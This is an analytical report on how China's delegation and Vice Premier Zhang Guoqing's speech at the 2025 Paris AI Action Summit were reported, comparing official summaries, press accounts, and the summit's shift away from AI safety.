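# How China's Presence and Zhang Guoqing's Message at the 2025 Paris AI Summit Were Received

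## What did Zhang Guoqing say in Paris, and why did China send him?

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France hosted it, with India as co-chair, and dropped the word "safety" from the title. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, interpreted the new name as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards AI adoption.

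China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi Jinping's "special representative", a title that marked him as speaking for Xi and not only for the government. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation. China signed the summit's non-binding statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Journalists and analysts drew many conclusions from Zhang's visit on little evidence. The public record of his speech is a few paragraphs of official summary, and some of the most repeated claims about his message are based only on his attendance.

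### Zhang's office and his record on AI

Zhang sits on the Politburo, the group of 24 officials near the top of the Chinese Communist Party, and is responsible in government for industry, information technology and work safety. Shortly before the summit, *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), published by the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, listed his AI-related public appearances, most of which were inspection tours of industry. In Shaanxi province in October 2023, he asked for faster digitalisation of factories with the help of AI. In Anhui in April 2024, he visited a maker of industrial robots, the carmaker Chery and the AI company iFLYTEK, and called for "the deep integration of AI with manufacturing". He toured AI companies and research institutes in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai that June, and in Gansu that October he asked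 for more help for small and medium-sized firms to go digital. The oldest entry is from 2018, when, as mayor of Tianjin, he urged the AI institutes of two local universities to find ways to commercialise their research.

Geopolitechs concluded from this that Zhang sees AI mainly as a matter of industrial development. That seems fair, though a vice premier responsible for industry would spend time in factories whatever his views on AI. Nothing in the entries connects his other duty, work safety, with AI safety.

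### The speech in three official summaries

Nobody appears to have published a full text of the speech in Chinese, English or French, but there are three official summaries. The longest is *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua. The state broadcaster CGTN published another, *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025). The third is a short passage in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), held two days after the speech.

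| Point in the speech | Xinhua | CGTN | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a driver of technological revolution and industrial change | Yes | Yes | No |
| China's "highly responsible" part in AI governance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The principle of "AI for good" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooperation on innovation, shared benefit, better global governance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
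| "A community with a shared future for mankind" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invitation | Global Developer Conference | World AI Conference | None |
| Day of the speech | Monday | Monday | Not given |

Accounts of Zhang's message agree on its main points. He described AI as an important force behind a new round of technological and industrial change. He said that China had governed it responsibly, and credited Xi with offering the world a Chinese solution in October 2023. He then asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance, and said China was willing to work with others on all of this.

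Much of this is stock official language. For instance, the phrase about a driving force of technological revolution and industrial transformation recurs in the first sentence of the action plan on AI governance that China issued in July 2025. None of the summaries mentions a figure, a new fund, a proposed institution or a criticism of another country. Such a speech can still matter, because repeating this language to foreign leaders commits the government to it, but the summaries don't show anything new in Zhang's message.

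Xinhua and CGTN disagree most clearly about which conference Zhang invited people to. Xinhua reported that he invited developer communities from around the world to the Global Developer Conference, due in Shanghai from 21 to 23 February. CGTN reported that he welcomed "all parties" to the 2025 World AI Conference, a larger annual event in the same city where China presents its proposals on AI governance. The first invitation was aimed at programmers and the second at governments and companies. He may well have issued both, with each outlet reporting only one. Beijing was certainly promoting the World AI Conference, because a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had already invited foreign countries to it on 7 February, and Guo pointed out on 12 February that the summit's closing statement mentioned it. Only Xinhua's text and its reprints support the invitation to the Global Developer Conference.

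Xinhua was also imprecise about who signed the closing statement. It reported that leaders and high-level representatives "from more than 30 countries" signed, but there were about 60 signatories. The writer may have counted the people in the group photograph.

Zhang also met President Emmanuel Macron, on Monday 10 February according to Xinhua. He passed on Xi's greetings and said China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and to develop relations "over the next 60 years", an allusion to the sixtieth anniversary of diplomatic ties in 2024. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said, in Xinhua's words, that France "firmly upholds strategic autonomy", the French term for not depending on any great power, including the United States. CGTN's shorter account omits that remark and reports only a general promise of more communication and cooperation. Apart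 from Macron's thanks, neither account mentions AI. Both accounts are Chinese, and the line about autonomy is the part of Macron's remarks that Xinhua chose to report. The magazine Beijing Review reprinted Xinhua's report but dated the meeting to 11 February and the group photograph to the 10th. This looks like an editing slip, since Xinhua's own captions give the reverse.

### Which event did he address?

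Xinhua and CGTN both report that Zhang spoke on Monday, but the heads of state and government did not meet in plenary until Tuesday. Monday's programme at the Grand Palais consisted of workshops and panels, according to *AI Action Summit kicks off in Paris* (2025) in the party-run newspaper Global Times. That evening, Macron hosted the leaders at a dinner at his official residence, the Élysée Palace. The Embassy of India, Paris (2025), counted this dinner as the start of the summit's "High-Level Segment", so a Chinese reporter could write that Zhang spoke "at the AI Action Summit" and mean the dinner.

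Dominique Seux, the only French journalist at the dinner, also reported that Zhang spoke, but the report comes indirectly, through a Telegraph story that the Turkish outlet Harici relayed in *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*. In this version, Vance left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". It is plausible that guests made remarks over the meal. According to The Spectator's transcript, Vance told the plenary the next morning that Macron had asked him at dinner whether he would like to speak.

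The Tuesday plenary is a less likely setting for Zhang's speech. In *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, Sanger (2025) described the opening for the reporters travelling with Vance. Macron spoke briefly, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi spoke at length, and Vance began at 10:50. Sanger does not mention Zhang, but the travelling reporters left after Vance's speech, so Zhang could have spoken later in the day.

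The dinner therefore fits the date best, but it fits the content less well. Trade and the United Nations appear in none of the three official summaries, and a conference for software developers would be an odd topic at a dinner with presidents, though somewhat less odd because chief executives of AI companies were also there. Either Zhang spoke on more than one occasion or the official summaries left out the passage that the one reported witness remembered, but the available evidence does not show which.

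### How a few sentences travelled

Foreign coverage added almost nothing to this record. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), repeated Xinhua's opening sentence, that China is willing to safeguard security and share achievements in AI to build a community with a shared future. It omitted "promote development", the first item in Xinhua's list. In Burundi, ABP (2025) reprinted the Xinhua text under its original headline. A search will find many reports of the speech, but they are not independent of one another, so their number should not increase confidence in what Zhang said.

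A different sentence spread through the Western and Indian press. On 10 February, before the leaders had met in plenary, AP (2025) listed Zhang among the prominent guests and took his attendance as a sign of Beijing's "deep interest" in shaping global standards for AI. AP worded this as an inference from his presence. A day later, in a report that Value The Markets carried as *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, the agency wrote that Zhang himself underscored "Beijing's intent to shape global AI standards at the summit". The Indian newspaper National Herald used nearly the same sentence in *Paris AI summit*, with "reinforced" in place of "underscored".

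Within a day, a journalist's interpretation of why Zhang came had become a claim about what he did. The interpretation may be right, since China states plainly in its published programme that it wants a say in AI standards. But none of the three summaries of the speech contains the word "standards", and "improve global governance" is a much vaguer request. Citing the speech as evidence of China's ambitions over standards therefore means relying on AP's interpretation.

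### The programme behind the phrases

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, is the only document that all three summaries mention. Because Zhang's recorded remarks are so general, it is the best guide to what he meant. China (2025) reprinted the full text in Chinese and English in a contribution to a United Nations panel on science and technology for development. The initiative has a preamble and eleven proposals.

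The preamble calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", and for frameworks, norms and standards based on broad consensus. The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, and official translators translate it either way. In the same contribution, the English version of a Shanghai declaration of July 2024 has "AI safety" where the Chinese has *anquan*. So where Xinhua's English text has Zhang offering to "safeguard security", he may have meant protection against accidents and misuse, national security, or both.

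Several of the proposals concern the rights of states. Every state, whatever its size, power or social system, should have the same right to build and use AI. Companies that supply AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country, and nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines", forming exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but it clearly refers to the United States, which by October 2023 had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for a year.

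The initiative promises developing countries more representation, along with international cooperation and assistance to narrow the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. It also calls for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology available on open-source terms. China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about a new international body to coordinate AI development, security and governance.

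Other provisions would have fit the agenda at Bletchley. China proposes testing and assessing AI by level of risk, and managing it differently by category. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, AI should always remain under human control, and major powers should be prudent with military uses. These are general principles, with no thresholds, deadlines or anyone to check compliance.

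Zhang's speech appears to draw selectively on the initiative. "AI for good" is the wording of one of the eleven proposals, and his lines about inclusiveness and shared benefit condense those on equal rights and developing countries. The summaries of his speech omit the initiative's more combative language on blocs and barriers, but Beijing made those points that week through its spokesperson, Guo. When a journalist from the French agency AFP asked on 12 February about Vance's attack on "authoritarian regimes", Guo replied that China opposed ideological dividing lines, an overstretched idea of national security and the politicising of trade and technology. Global Times had reported nearly the same words from Guo on 10 February, in answer to questions about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Going by the published record, Zhang delivered the more agreeable part of China's message, though he spoke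 a little more sharply in the room if Seux's recollection is right.

### Why Zhang?

China's official reason for the visit had as much to do with France as with AI. On 7 February, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) that Zhang would be in France from 9 to 12 February at the host's invitation. Asked for details at that day's briefing, the spokesperson Lin Jian cited the joint declaration on AI and global governance that the two countries had issued during Xi's state visit to France in May 2024. In it, China said it was willing to attend the summit that France was planning. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024), both governments also committed themselves to secure, reliable and trustworthy AI systems. Lin called Zhang's trip "a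 concrete step" in carrying out what the leaders had agreed. He added that it showed a major AI power's responsible approach to both development and safety, and that China hoped to advance the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

Outside observers paid more attention to Zhang's rank. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called the choice "a significant elevation in diplomatic engagement" over Bletchley, where a vice minister had represented China. Geopolitechs made the same comparison and noted that the vice minister came from the Ministry of Science and Technology and had no title from Xi. The rise in rank is not in dispute, but it has at least two possible causes, and the comparison with Bletchley alone cannot distinguish between them. China may have come to care more about the international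 governance of AI, which is how Concordia AI interpreted it. Or it may have cared about Macron, who had received Xi nine months earlier and whose summit was a gathering of heads of state. Lin's explanation and Macron's thanks both point to the second motive, though China could have had both.

Others focused on Zhang's portfolio. Dang's *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*, in the South China Morning Post, introduced him as the vice-premier "in charge of industrial policies" and reported the news alongside DeepSeek's sudden success. Geopolitechs described him as a high-ranking "pro-AI industry official" and asked what his selection meant for China's approach to AI governance, but did not offer an answer. One could speculate that Beijing chose him because it regards AI as an industrial matter and was glad to see safety recede.

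Zhang was apparently not the first official named for the summit, which complicates both readings. On 4 February, three days before the announcement, AFP's *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) listed "China's Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang" among the most prominent guests. Ding outranks Zhang as executive vice premier and one of the seven members of the party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. He also heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, and in January he had spoken at Davos about the dangers of unrestrained competition in AI. If AFP was right, China sent someone well above the vice minister it sent in 2023 but a step below the man the French expected, and it replaced its senior official for science and technology with its senior official for industry.

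No public explanation of the change has come to light. Lin did not mention Ding, and AFP gave no source for his name (the French diplomat it cited had confirmed only Vance). AFP may have been wrong, or may have reported a plan that Beijing had never settled. Ding had also been in Europe a few weeks earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported on 24 January, in *Spokesperson Mao Ning of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025), that he had concluded visits to Switzerland and the Netherlands. A second trip so soon might have been inconvenient, but nobody in Beijing has given that as the reason. This uncertainty most weakens the argument that China sent Zhang because of his portfolio, since his background in industry may have had little to do with the choice if he was a late replacement.

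Once in Paris, the delegation did not make much of its rank. Geopolitechs, whose writer attended several side events, considered the high-level delegation the most notable thing on the Chinese side but said it had "remained quite low-key". This is only a partial view, since someone at the side events would have seen little of what Zhang did among the leaders. But it is consistent with the fact that China apparently did not publish his speech, which it could have done if it had wanted the world to study it.

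## How did DeepSeek and the rivalry with the United States shape the coverage?

Zhang's delegation kept a low profile in Paris, but the success of DeepSeek, a previously little-known Chinese start-up, had already made China one of the summit's main topics. Journalists therefore covered Zhang's visit mostly as part of a contest with the United States. The clash they reported was partly real and partly a result of how they arranged the material.

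### DeepSeek-R1 and the alarm before the summit

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alter them and use them commercially.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1 from its own general language model, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem many times, and the training pushed it towards the attempts that scored above average. The researchers also added a small set of worked examples to make its reasoning readable. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, against 79.2% for o1, a reasoning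 model from the American company OpenAI.

DeepSeek's famous cost figure, about $5.6 million, is for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and left out all earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1, $294,000, until September 2025. The figure circulating before the Paris summit therefore covered one training run, not the cost of building the company's models from scratch. In a report carried by The Standard, AFP was careful to attribute the claim of a "relatively low budget" to DeepSeek.

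On 27 January, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

On 29 January, US Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning trade in AI technology with China. On 6 February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek's app from federal government devices. Other governments were also worried about where users' data went. MLex's *China denies data requests amid global restrictions on AI model DeepSeek* (2025) reports that journalists in Beijing asked that day about restrictions in South Korea, Italy, Australia, the United States, India and Japan. The Foreign Ministry replied that China had never required companies to collect or store data unlawfully.

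In Paris on the eve of the summit, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called DeepSeek's model probably the best work he had seen from China, but said it contained no new scientific advance. Hassabis runs a competitor, so he had reason to play it down, but his assessment fits the timing. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, in December. R1 showed that a Chinese company could catch up quickly and give the result away, not that it had taken the lead. The position is similar in late 2026. The best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months.

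R1 also complicated a common description of Chinese AI. *JD Vance says the main reason he’s attending the global AI summit* (Corbet, Madhani and Adamson, 2025), an AP report from 10 February, described a three-way race in which Europe regulated and invested, the United States left companies alone, and China expanded through "state-backed tech giants". DeepSeek, however, was a start-up that had grown out of a hedge fund. The state's interest became visible once the company was succeeding. Singer noted that Premier Li Qiang had invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report.

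Zhang seems not to have used any of this. The official summaries of his speech don't mention DeepSeek, and International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* called China "relatively quiet" given the stir the company had caused.

### Vance's warning and Beijing's reply

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the morning of 11 February. He made four main points, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025): American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. None of the four was about China, and much of the speech attacked European rules.

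Vance did not name China in the passages about it. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI software to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and he promised that the administration would block such efforts. In the recording published by Grabien, he warned the other governments in the room that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term" and would chain a country to "an authoritarian master" intent on seizing its information infrastructure. He gave the examples of surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which he described as cheap, subsidised exports. He added that if a deal seemed too good to be true, they should remember the Silicon Valley saying that people who do not pay for a product are the product.

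That last line fits a free Chinese chatbot well, and Vance may have meant it to. But his examples were older than DeepSeek, and it was reporters who brought up the company. AFP put its paragraph on DeepSeek directly after the quotation about the authoritarian master. *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI* (Garver, 2025), from the American broadcaster VOA, followed Vance's warning with the news that several countries had restricted the app. This context is useful, but a quick reader could easily think Vance had attacked DeepSeek by name.

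Garver thought that Vance "appeared to warn" other nations against the kind of collaboration that Zhang had just offered. An analysis in Worldcrunch instead interpreted Vance's remarks as a response to Macron, who had said on Monday that he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including China. Both readings are reasonable given the timing, but Washington had been warning its allies against Chinese 5G equipment for years, and Vance could have written the whole speech before he landed in France. Zhang, who offered to share China's achievements, was certainly competing for the same audience as Vance, who said that America wanted to be the "partner of choice".

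Zhang's reported offer to cooperate came on Monday, and the summit's statement came out on Tuesday without an American signature, so his offer was not a reaction to the US refusal. Coda Story overstated the contrast between the two countries by presenting China's offer as coming while the United States was refusing to join in.

The Foreign Ministry's reply to Vance on 12 February was milder than some headlines suggested. Daily Excelsior's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI* reported that Beijing had "hit out" at the vice president, but the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was repeating what he had said two days earlier, before Vance spoke. The state newspaper China Daily had asked him then about DeepSeek. According to the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he declined to discuss the company and then said that China takes AI safety seriously,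 supports its entrepreneurs, helps developing countries and favours open-source technology. He ended with China's usual objection to ideological dividing lines and to overstretching national security, and repeated part of it at the same briefing when Bloomberg asked about reported plans for antitrust investigations of American companies.

On 12 February, AFP asked Guo about Vance's remarks and the American refusal to sign. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he repeated his DeepSeek answer in slightly shorter form, keeping the sentence on ideology word for word. He did not mention Vance or the United States, and did not answer the question about the refusal. AFP's story, *China says it opposes ‘politicising’ technology after Vance’s warning*, published by Free Malaysia Today, is accurate about the words and the order of events. The Chinese state newspaper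 Global Times used the most exact verb, reporting in *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences, says FM on Vance’s remarks* (2025) that Guo "reiterated" the position. Its stronger language came from Shen Yi, an academic at Fudan University, who said that "hegemony" was the main barrier to the progress of AI.

The reply is weak evidence of how Chinese officials took Vance's speech, because they had settled on the wording before he gave it. Beijing may still have reused the prepared answer to look calm beside him.

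### What happened at the Élysée dinner?

Macron gave a dinner for the leaders on the evening of 10 February. Several reports said that Vance left because of Zhang, or at about the time Zhang spoke, but they disagree on important details.

Only Dominique Seux's version, which reached Harici through the Telegraph, has a named witness. Seux said that Vance left when Zhang began praising trade and the UN, and that Vance clearly perceived the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism". A guest could see Vance leave, but the claim about how he perceived the speech is a judgement, and it has passed through two newsrooms and at least one translation.

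Worldcrunch's analysis puts Vance's departure slightly earlier, "just before" Zhang took the floor. The Times, in a report that Storyfa reproduced as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, wrote that Vance walked out "in protest at comments by China". Neither outlet names a source, and the Times does not say what the comments were.

The difference between "when" and "just before" may be only a few seconds, but it matters a great deal for judging Vance's motive. If he left before Zhang began, he cannot have been protesting what Zhang said over dinner. He might have been refusing to listen, which would also be a snub, or he might simply have been leaving.

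The official American record doesn't show whether Vance left the dinner early. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025*, recorded for the travelling press that Vance's motorcade reached the palace at 8:26 pm for "an informal working dinner" and that he went inside. Sanger sent that report at 9:11 pm and signed off with "Good night". The reporters were not in the room and had stopped filing before such a dinner would normally end, so the lack of any mention of an early exit is hardly evidence against one.

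Vance's remarks about the dinner the next day were friendly. He opened his speech by thanking Macron for the "lovely dinner", according to The Spectator's transcript, and joked that he had declined an invitation to speak because he was there for the company and the free wine. When he met Narendra Modi that afternoon, Modi called the dinner "a very good get together" and Vance agreed that it was "very nice", according to a pool report by Cat Zakrzewski of The Washington Post. Vance may have been speaking out of courtesy to his host, so his remarks do not rule out a walkout in protest. But a protest is usually meant to be noticed, and none of the reports quotes Vance or his staff as saying that he made one.

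Vance attended the dinner, and Macron invited him to speak. He probably left early, around the time of Zhang's turn. All three accounts agree on that, but two give no source and might depend on Seux. His motive is unknown. He had flown in that morning with his young children and had a major speech to give the next day, so an early night is as possible as a protest. A careful retelling would attribute the story to Seux and not call the departure a protest.

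If Seux heard correctly, Zhang praised trade and the United Nations three weeks into Donald Trump's second term, when Trump was raising tariffs and withdrawing from UN bodies. The praise may have been a pointed remark that named no one, like the one Vance made the next morning.

### Did Zhang come to shape global standards?

AP drew the broadest conclusion from Zhang's visit, that it showed Beijing's intent to shape global AI standards. In its 11 February report, AP went further and wrote that Zhang himself had "reinforced" this intent. However, the version in the American newspaper Dayton Daily News contains no supporting quotation, and the official summaries of his speech do not mention standards.

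AP may well be right about what Beijing wants, since the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for international standards based on broad consensus. But a government that wants to help write the rules doesn't necessarily want to write them alone. AP's sentence allows either reading, though its account of a "race for AI dominance" suggests the more aggressive one. The same report called China's signature on the Paris statement "a surprise move", but a refusal would have been more surprising, because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit in 2023.

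People on the Chinese side discussed standards in Paris, though more as a worry than as a plan. Geopolitechs described a view that the United States had used the network of Western AI safety institutes to set common methods for testing models, creating a de facto regulatory framework that excluded China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would then feel compelled to build its own standards in opposition, and that AI governance would split into blocs as internet governance had. These were private impressions, reported without names, and they don't establish what Zhang's instructions were. But they suggest that China may have sent a senior official to avoid being excluded, a motive that AP's wording misses.

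### Why few Chinese attendees expected a turn to Europe

Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some of the Chinese attendees, Geopolitechs reported. Many had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on how to govern AI safety, but they saw the American vice president criticise EU law in front of the president of the European Commission. Some speculated that the rift would make room for cooperation between China and the EU, but most were sceptical because the two had deep ideological and policy differences. They also expected a more ambitious EU to become another rival for computing power, talent and funding.

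Events at the summit support the sceptics. European leaders did not respond to Vance by moving towards Beijing. Macron said that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" and presented it as a "third way" that would depend on neither the United States nor China. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defended common European rules but promised to cut red tape. Sanger noted that she praised Vance's speech for its optimism when they met that afternoon. Italy was also among the countries that had already restricted DeepSeek.

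Beijing tried to benefit from the quarrel between the United States and Europe. At the Munich Security Conference a few days later, where Vance again shocked Europeans, Foreign Minister Wang Yi met several European officials on the sidelines. The following month, Robertson's *Europe Tempted by Closer Relations With China Following Trump’s Hostility* described a new Chinese "charm offensive" in Europe but found that barriers to cooperation persisted. By then the subjects were trade and the war in Ukraine, on which Europe and Beijing disagreed at least as seriously as they did on AI.

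## Did the summit's turn from safety to "action" suit Beijing?

Macron and Vance disagreed over regulation, but CSIS noted that both wanted the summit to focus more on opportunity and investment and less on risk. Beijing had good reasons to welcome that shift. But in the weeks around the summit, senior Chinese figures warned about the dangers of AI in stronger terms than the Paris statement used, so the shift suited only some of China's stated aims.

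### What changed between Bletchley and Paris

China signed the main text of both the Bletchley and Paris summits. The UK government published the first as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and CNW (2025), a Canadian press-release service, carried the second in full.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Names no severe risk; promises to address risks to "information integrity" |
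| Testing | Says developers of the most powerful models have a strong responsibility to test them; plans testing tools and government expertise | Has nothing on safety testing; promises more work on "AI transparency" |
| Follow-up on safety | Plans a research network on frontier AI safety and further safety summits | Commends Bletchley and Seoul and notes their voluntary commitments |
| Developing countries | Welcomes policies that help them build AI capacity | Puts access to AI first among six priorities |

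Neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Paris statement is binding, and the Bletchley text qualifies many of its promises with "as appropriate". But the governments at Bletchley agreed that the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier AI") posed special dangers, and they set an agenda for studying those dangers. The Paris statement has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. However, the statement doesn't mention catastrophe or loss of control, and it has no plan for measuring either.

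The Paris statement also left out work that governments had begun in Seoul. There they had agreed to work out the level at which a model's risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *Leaked*, published a draft of the statement dated 30 January and pointed out that it did not mention these thresholds. The final text is almost identical to the draft.

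That early date helps show who removed the safety language. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, relayed a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final statement refers to the environment and the UN. It omits existential risk, but that was already missing on 30 January, and the summit's French chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". France therefore seems to have made most of the change by its own choice. None of these accounts attributes any of it to China.

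### Who signed, and why did two governments refuse?

Reports disagree on the number of signatories. The list CNW carried has 60, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* shortened this to "60 countries", while CSIS counted 61 countries and blocs. A late signature would explain the difference. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* put the total at 60 signatories "so far".

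All 27 EU members are on the list, as are 23 of the 29 parties to the Bletchley Declaration. The six missing are the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries besides the United States and Britain had refused to sign. The list is consistent with that, but the missing countries did not necessarily refuse.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. Washington gave no reason on the day, but according to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. London said it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions around national security". A British minister repeated this explanation almost word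 for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July (Twycross, 2025).

Britain complained that the statement covered too little, while the United States apparently thought it covered too much. Some observers doubted Britain's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC it was hard to see what the government disagreed with. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI safety institute, had told Transformer that if the United States didn't sign, Britain should strongly consider not signing either. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States.

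### What the critics wanted instead

Many of the people who had welcomed Bletchley were dismayed. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign the text, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just deprioritised it. Companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around Paris, and the first International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts had just published, was discussed in a back room.

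Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". His statement is often cited as a plea for safety, and he did want governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to measure dangers such as help with biological weapons. But his first point was that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian states could not use it for military dominance, and he asked for more attention to controlling the supply of chips. Beijing had been protesting against American chip controls for more than two years. A summit on Amodei's terms would have suited China much less than the one Macron held.

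In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats, though they too called the meeting a missed opportunity.

### What Beijing gained

The statement's priorities closely resemble China's. It calls for wider access to AI, help for developing countries and more international coordination, and it endorses the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had called for most of this in 2023. The statement also favours open models "in compliance with countries frameworks". This would please Beijing, which had just seen DeepSeek succeed with a free model and which insists on each state's right to make its own rules.

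China gave up nothing by signing the summit's statement. The text commits signatories to AI that is "human rights based", which might have caused difficulties in a binding treaty, but no one will check whether they comply. Because the United States did not sign, China could appear the more cooperative of the two powers just by adding its name alongside dozens of others.

The change also gave AI safety institutes a smaller role, which was no loss to Beijing because China was outside their network. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU had pledged to set up such institutes and connect them. China attended the summit but "notably abstained", according to *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC. When the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not a member, though a few Chinese experts joined some sessions. Stanford's DigiChina project, in *What do we know about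 China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), could not determine whether China was absent because it had been too slow to create an institute or because the others had wanted to keep it out.

Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, counted China among the countries whose leaders were "squarely focused on harnessing AI for domestic growth". On that view, the summit had shifted to a position Beijing already held.

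### Ding's brakes and Fu Ying's warning

Chinese leaders were still warning about AI's dangers, however. On 21 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected threat. He said that China would not join in reckless competition. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that drivers must be able to rely on them to accelerate with confidence on a motorway. Concordia AI considered the "gray rhino" label significant because top officials rarely apply it to a particular risk, and its earlier uses in finance had accompanied government action.

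Ding's warning was also useful to Beijing, which could direct a complaint about unrestrained competition at American export controls. The comparison with brakes is an argument for driving fast safely rather than for slowing down. But it treats safety as a condition of development, and the Paris statement included little about what that would require.

Soon after the summit, on 25 February, China's revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks that the authorities should monitor, according to Concordia AI. Three days later, Xi discussed AI safety at a Politburo study session on public security. Neither step set rules for developers, but both suggest that the government was still interested in the issue.

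In Paris, the most prominent Chinese voice on safety was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025), from her own research centre, Tsinghua CISS, covers a panel on 10 February that she shared with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. She described two levels of concern in China, the misuse and failure of today's applications and the risks of future technology, and added geopolitical interference as a third. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

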